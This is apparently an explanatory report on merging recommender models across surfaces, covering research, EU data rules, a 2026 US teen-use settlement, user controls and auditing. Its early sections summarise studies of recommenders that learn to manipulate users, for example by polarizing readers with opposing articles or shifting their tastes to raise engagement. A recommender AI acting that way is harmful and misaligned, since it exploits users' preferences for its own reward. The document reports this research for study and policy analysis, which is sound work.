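A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The audience may change because some people leave, as when inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers, or because those who stay develop new interests. Such a shift is not always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works changes its own data by reducing the number of collisions.

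Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning method would not find that behaviour even with unlimited training. A ranker that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for making its audience more predictable next month, so its incentive to do so is present but hidden. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the stated goal stays the same.

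Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game. At each step the learner either cooperates, which loses it half a point now and adds a full point at the next step, or defects. A learner that counts only the current step should defect every time and score −0.5 per step, although constant cooperation would score 0. Ordinary learners did defect, as intended. The researchers then used *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alters their settings. Large populations now often cooperated, although each learner still counted only its current reward. Copies that happened to cooperate later scored better, so population-based training kept them.

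The same happened in a toy news recommender, with 20 copies in each population and 20 runs. The simulation assumed that an article in the top position always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users return more often if the article suits them. Some drift in interests was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether the outer loop, population-based training, would increase it. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy and less below that level, which suggests that only fairly strong learners can exploit the shift.

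A company's launch process resembles this outer loop because it keeps the changes that raise use. If a new version of a ranker raises use partly by narrowing the tastes of the people in its test group, the company will keep it even if nobody intended the narrowing. This can happen with separate rankers as easily as with a shared model.

### When training looks ahead

Training for long-term reward can reveal the incentive without any outer loop. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes, represented as directions, started out similar and drifted towards whatever they expected to enjoy most from the recommender. Users with certain other tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them.

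An item's value to a user is the dot product of a vector for the user's tastes and a vector for the item. If a person's tastes move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an item at (0, 1) is worth 1 by their new tastes and 0 by their old ones. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by users' current tastes, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two are rough standards for what people would want without the recommender's influence. The penalty in the table is used to train a recommender to do well on all three.

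| Score | Next step only | Long-term | Next step, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-term training raised engagement by 31 per cent over next-step training, but users would have found its choices worthless by the standards they started with. Next-step training also moved people's tastes in the same direction, though less. The penalised long-term recommender had the best sum, as expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained it on that sum. Its engagement was 30 per cent below that of the unpenalised long-term version, a loss that they call slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily. They say that they chose a setting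 in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that this may not happen in real settings.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows step by step what such a strategy can look like. By its definition, a recommender exploits *user tampering* if, in at least one situation, it learns to make a different choice from the one it would have learned if recommendations did not affect people's preferences. This definition separates influence that looks deliberate from the side effects that any recommender has.

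Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes such users more likely to click on their own side's articles, an effect they base loosely on polarization research. They trained the recommender on five types of user with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each option by trial and error.

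It learned a three-phase strategy. It spent about a quarter of the session finding out where the user stood, then showed mainly opposing articles, and finally showed articles from the user's own side for the second half. It showed centrists, whom the opposing articles did not polarize, what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with types of user missing from the training data.

Showing a left-wing user some right-wing articles first can increase total clicks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article shown raises the chance of a click on later left-wing ones by 4 percentage points. Showing 30 left-wing articles yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles and then 22 left-wing ones yields 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.72 ≈ 16.6 clicks. Each right-wing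 article loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and adds 0.04 for each left-wing article shown later, so it increases the total only if at least eight left-wing articles follow. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click would never show a right-wing article to this user.

In the simulation, the polarizing strategy had only a small advantage. A crude alternative, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept to the source with the best record, earned similar rewards. Training still settled on the polarizing strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the process. An engineer who looked only at total clicks would have little reason to suspect that the system was polarizing users.

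### Do more surfaces strengthen the incentive?

All three studies simulated a single recommender. None varied the number of surfaces, although Krueger and colleagues varied the number of competing copies. The studies show that incentives to change people can arise from an outer loop or from long-term training, but they contain no direct evidence on merging models across surfaces.

However, the click example suggests how merging might matter. Suppose the user will see five more articles in the feed and five on a separate news page. A feed ranker that counts only its own clicks loses 0.3 clicks by showing the opposing article and gains 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 later, so it doesn't show the article. With a joint goal over both pages, the later gain is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so the ranker shows it. Separate goals weaken the incentive to change someone because some of the benefit goes to other rankers.

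One of Krueger and colleagues' remedies, *context swapping*, works on this principle. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any shift they cause. It greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in their small games but failed in the news recommender. Separate rankers may therefore offer some protection, though probably not much. But a joint goal also discourages changes in people's tastes that make them leave, because it counts the harm to other surfaces. Sharing a network changes none of this if each surface keeps its own goal.

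A shared model's influence could also be harder for people to resist. Earlier models of opinion drift usually assumed that people consume everything a system recommends, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who cut back, on the theory that opinions return to a baseline once the influence weakens. Cutting back on one surface works less well if the same model also chooses what appears on the others.

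Some evidence from experiments with people suggests that recommendations change tastes, at least briefly. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), listeners saw a cue showing whether a system expected them to like or dislike a song, then heard the song and rated it. The cues shifted their ratings, and "dislike" cues had more effect when listeners trusted the system more. Controlled experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together increased audience polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. Neither study compared one recommender with several.

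Influence can also outlast the decision that caused it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains this with a campaign that temporarily boosted reminder videos for people who were active late at night. People's responses to the boost enter the data the recommender learns from, so they can affect what it shows after the boost ends. With a shared model, responses to a boost in the feed could also affect search and notifications.

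The concern about influence is plausible but unproven. The simulations give good reason to watch systems that optimize a joint goal over a long horizon, but much less reason to worry about a backbone that only predicts the next action, no matter how many surfaces use it.

### Engagement and what people say they want

The four properties concern how well a system pursues its goal, but the goal matters too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far Twitter's engagement ranking departed from what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then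 rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

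SD, the standard deviation, measures how much the answers for the most recent tweets varied. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than a plain list of recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. So for political content, the algorithm increased use while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

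Ranking by stated preferences is not a simple fix. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, the feeds contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also note that a study of Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's dislike of the other party over periods of up to three months.

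Later work has looked for better ways to learn what people want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports surveys of young adults in the United States, who also designed news feeds for imagined people according to their own values. It concludes that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to engagement ranking. These methods show what people choose on reflection, but are weaker evidence of what they would use every day. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a more realistic set-up, in which people compare Twitter's ranking with the tweets in their own feeds reordered by a chosen value. But the engagement algorithm had already selected the tweets in both feeds, so the comparison gives no evidence about the tweets the algorithm left out.

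Engagement and reported satisfaction can also rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, a method that trains a short-video recommender partly on users' answers to questionnaires. In a seven-day A/B test, reported satisfaction rose, dissatisfaction fell, and people spent more time in the app. A week is too short to establish sustained value to users, though the paper presents the result as evidence of it.

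Such papers use the word "satisfaction" in different ways. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which describes an addition to EASQ and to another recommender, counts retention, time in the app, video views and likes as measures of user satisfaction. Meta's Lattice paper uses the word for a gain in ads quality. An A/B test that defines satisfaction as engagement cannot detect a difference between the two, however many models the company runs.

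### The comparison nobody has published

A search of research preprints found no experiment that isolates how a shared model, compared with separate rankers, affects people's wellbeing, regret or total time spent. A journal or a company's internal records may contain one. The closest public results are live tests such as Tubi's, but Tubi's new model had a different design from the old system as well as being shared, and the company did not report whether viewers were glad about the extra time they spent.

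A company could run the missing test with four randomly chosen groups of users:

| | Separate goal for each surface | Joint goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Shared backbone | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of sharing when the goals stay the same, and comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of a joint goal without sharing. If group 4 gained more than those two effects combined, sharing and a joint goal would reinforce each other. This outcome would most support the idea of a more general optimizer.

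After several months, the company could give all four groups the same simple recommender for a few weeks. Any remaining differences in what people choose would be evidence that the earlier systems had changed their tastes, since everyone would now have the same options. Measuring only time in the app would miss such changes.

The test would also need to ask people whether they regret the time they spent. Suppose 20 per cent say yes, and the company wants to detect a change of one percentage point. By the usual rule of 16σ²/δ², it needs 16 × 0.16 / 0.0001, or about 26,000 answers in each group. If 1 per cent of people answer the survey, the company would have to show it to 2.6 million people per group, which a platform the size of Instagram could easily do.

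## Legal limits and user controls on pooled data and shared models

European rules restrict which records about one person a company may combine. Since August 2026, a US court order has also restricted how long many American teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. Luo and colleagues, who built Meta's Lattice, list policy and regulation among the reasons data is split between models.

### Combining one person's data across services

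The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that the European Commission designates. For each one, the Commission lists its *core platform services*. Meta's include Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its advertising service. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from doing any of the following unless the user consents:

- combining personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services or from other companies' services
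- using personal data from a core platform service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse
- signing people in to its other services in order to combine their data
- using data from other companies' sites and apps that rely on its platform to target ads

The company has to offer a specific choice. If a person refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

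This consent is required for combining data across services, so a company can usually merge surfaces within one service without it. Facebook's home feed and search page belong to the same service, but an event sequence that mixes Facebook and Instagram activity requires consent. Passing activity from either app to the advertising service also requires it. The Commission has also designated LinkedIn, so Microsoft needs consent to add LinkedIn histories to data from its other products. Netflix and Pinterest are not gatekeepers, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, still applies to them.

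Suppose a person has 600 events on Facebook and 400 on Instagram. If the person consents to pooling them, both apps' rankers could use all 1,000. Otherwise, each ranker uses only the events from its own app.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a shared backbone, because Article 5(2) regulates personal data and does not mention model parameters. Meta could train one network on a person's Facebook and Instagram histories but treat them as if they belonged to two different people. No single record would then combine the two services, though what the network learned from Facebook activity would still affect predictions on Instagram, and a regulator might regard that as using the data in another service. Even if Meta trained the network only on people who agreed to combine their histories, people who refused would still get predictions from it, based on less of their own history.

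### The German case and the 2023 ruling

In 2019, before the Digital Markets Act existed, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from requiring users to let the company combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. It treated this requirement as an abuse of Facebook's dominant position, because people who wanted to use the network had no real way to refuse.

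Facebook challenged the order, and a German court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In July 2023, the court held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that a competition authority may consider breaches of the GDPR when it investigates an abuse of dominance, provided it cooperates with the privacy regulators. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance is a reason to doubt that users consented freely. Users must be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

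The court also doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service, even if users find it useful, but left the final assessment to the German court. On that reasoning, the limits on pooling data could apply to the ranking of ordinary posts as well as ads. Meta later gave users more control over whether to link their accounts. It withdrew its appeal in 2024, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case.

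### Consent, payment and less personalized ads

In November 2023, citing the court's remark about a fee, Meta let EU users either pay a monthly subscription for Facebook and Instagram without ads or use the apps for free if they consented to Meta combining their data for personalised ads.

In April 2025, the Commission decided that this choice broke Article 5(2) and fined Meta €200 million, because users had no option that used less of their data and was otherwise equivalent to the free service. The fine covered the period from March 2024, when the duties took effect, to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with *less personalized ads*. Meta said it would choose these ads based mainly on what a person was viewing in the current session, along with their age, location, gender and how they respond to ads. Some of these ads could not be skipped.

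The new option removes most of the input that makes a shared ads model valuable. A single session may contain a few dozen events, compared with thousands in GEM's longest histories. Meta could probably still use the same network for these requests, since Lattice's small models already work without some user embeddings, but the predictions would be worse.

In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) reported that it was still discussing the option with the Commission and warned that further changes could significantly reduce its European revenue. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had committed to let EU users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission did not declare the matter closed and planned to gather evidence on how many people chose each option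 and with what effect. The commitment concerns ads, so it does not by itself change how Meta ranks posts.

### Two hours a day across two apps

On 26 August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general of US states, territories and the District of Columbia. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that they had accused the company of using features that encouraged excessive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) put the payments at up to approximately $18.59 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a judge in Oakland signed the judgment on the day of the announcement, which began a six-month period for the product changes.

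The terms, as Meta (2026) set them out in its announcement, count different things:

| Limit for under-18s | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day | Facebook and Instagram together, including extra accounts that Meta detects |
| Prompts at 60 and 90 minutes | Total use that day |
| Prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use | Screen time on Facebook or Instagram |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | The hour, on both apps |
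| Muted notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | The hour, except for direct messages and security alerts |

These are defaults, and a teenager needs a parent's permission to turn off the two-hour limit. Direct messaging is exempt from the time limit and the night block. The announcement doesn't specify whether switching between the two apps restarts the 15-minute count.

Of these measures, only the two-hour limit caps what a joint goal could gain from moving a teenager between the two apps:

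minutes on Facebook + minutes on Instagram ≤ 120

Suppose a teenager would spend 90 minutes a day on Instagram and 60 on Facebook without any limits. A two-hour limit on each app would change nothing, but a combined two-hour limit would remove 30 minutes. Once the teenager is certain to reach the combined limit, a system that maximises total time gains nothing by making either app more absorbing that day. Two separate rankers, each maximising time on its own app, could still take minutes from each other.

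The limit does not stop a joint system from shifting a user's time to the app that earns more per minute. If Instagram earned 0.6 cents a minute and Facebook 0.4, a teenager who spent an hour on each would bring in 60 cents. Moving all that time to Instagram would bring in 72 cents with no increase in total use.

If YouTube and TikTok accepted similar terms, Meta's daily limit would become one hour per app, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A teenager could still spend two hours on the two apps, but Meta could no longer move the whole allowance to one of them. Someone who spends 90 minutes on Instagram and 20 on Facebook would have their total cut from 110 minutes to 80. About 30 per cent of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and making matching payments.

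A daily limit also doesn't restrict how many days a week a teenager uses the apps. A teenager who reaches two hours on four days a week uses them for 8 hours, and a system with a long horizon could raise this to 14 by bringing the teenager back on the other three days. In New Mexico, which stayed out of the agreement along with Florida, a judge ordered a cap of 90 hours a month for under-18s, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026). This cap is looser overall than two hours a day, which comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, and it would allow five hours of use on a Saturday.

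Neither limit counts time on other companies' apps. Meta argues that teenagers who run out of time on one app move to another. This claim serves Meta's interests, but it is also plausible. Researchers could test it by comparing teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring states.

To enforce a limit on total use, Meta has to recognise the same teenager on both apps and across accounts, which requires some of the linking that Article 5(2) restricts in Europe. The conflict is manageable because the article allows processing that a legal obligation requires, and a timer needs only an identity and a count of minutes, not a record of what the teenager watched.

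### Does a stated preference follow the person?

Instagram's "Your Algo" lets people see the topics the app associates with them and ask for more or less of each. Instagram introduced it for Reels, its short videos, and said it would extend it to other parts of the app. Facebook has a separate control, "Shape Your Feed", for its own feed. Someone who asks for fewer diet videos in Reels therefore may not see a change in their ads, notifications or Facebook feed.

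Whether the request carries over depends on where the company stores it. Engineers can put it in one surface's value formula:

score = Σₖ wₖ pₖ − β × (1 if the item is about the unwanted topic, otherwise 0)

Suppose a diet video scores 0.10 from predicted actions and a cookery video scores 0.08. With β = 0.05 in Reels, the diet video's score drops to 0.05 and the cookery video ranks first. Facebook's formula has no such term, so the diet video still ranks first there, even if both apps use the same network.

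Engineers could instead add the request to the pooled event sequence, which every surface's model takes as input, but the request's effect would be uncertain. A model trained to predict the next event learns what people do after asking for fewer diet videos. If many of them still click on diet videos, the model will keep predicting clicks. An ads ranker might treat the request as a sign of interest in dieting. A request that must be honored on every surface needs a rule in each surface's formula or a shared filter before ranking.

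Applying every preference to all surfaces would also cause problems. A person tired of football in the feed may still want match results from search, so a good control would let people apply a request to one surface or to all.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of such a feed when they switch sections or restart the app. Under the American agreement, teenagers can make a non-algorithmic feed their default, and parents can require it. Meta does not specify whether a choice made on Instagram will also apply on Facebook.

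### Correcting and auditing one model

Merging models lets engineers fix a mistake in fewer places. If they correct a teacher model that overstates click rates, every student model that copied the error recovers as it continues training. With hundreds of independent models, they would have to find and correct the error in each one.

The correction takes time to spread. Stored embeddings keep the old error until a background job replaces them, and small models keep it until they train on new predictions. Engineers also have to check every surface for negative transfer.

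A shared backbone reduces an auditor's work, but the auditor still needs to examine each surface. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether four surfaces promote extreme dieting to teenagers. One test of the backbone could show whether it predicts that a particular group will engage with such posts. The regulator would then need each surface's value formula to learn whether that prediction puts the posts at the top, and samples of what teenagers saw.

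Limits on outcomes are easier to audit. An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with the American agreement every year for five years. However many models Meta runs, the auditor can check whether the apps close after two hours. The agreement also sets up a research foundation that will receive data from users who consent. Neither arrangement, as Meta describes it, requires the company to show how its shared models use a teenager's activity. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the underlying data practices still need to be dealt with.

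### Removing one surface's influence

If a regulator asks how much search data contributes to what people see in the feed, a company with a shared backbone has to train another version without the search data and compare the two. Separate rankers that share no data don't require this test, because search data contributes nothing to the feed. The result for a shared backbone may also depend on which other data the model was trained on, as the research on grouping domains found. Four surfaces give 15 possible combinations of training data, and a company is unlikely to train a very large model 15 times to answer the question.

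Deleting data is also harder. Meta can erase a person's Instagram records from its logs, but the network's parameters still reflect what it learned from them. Netflix restarts its pretraining every month, so deleted records could stop influencing new versions of its foundation model within weeks, though models that had already copied the old version may still reflect them. If a company continuously trains the same network, the influence only fades as new data arrives.

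Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The company had to delete data it had collected unlawfully from children under 13 and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that a regulator may order a developer to erase an AI model trained on unlawfully processed data.

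If a regulator ordered a company to delete models trained on data it should not have used, and that data had trained only one surface's ranker, the company could use a simpler ranker while it trained a replacement. If the data had trained a backbone shared by the feed, search and ads, the order would affect all three, along with any smaller models that had copied the backbone. A regulator might hesitate to impose so large a penalty for a fault in one surface's data. Companies can reduce the problem by recording which data trained each version and by saving versions trained without sensitive sources, such as teenagers' activity. Pinterest's separate branches for each surface do not solve it, because deleting the search branch leaves what the shared layers learned from search.
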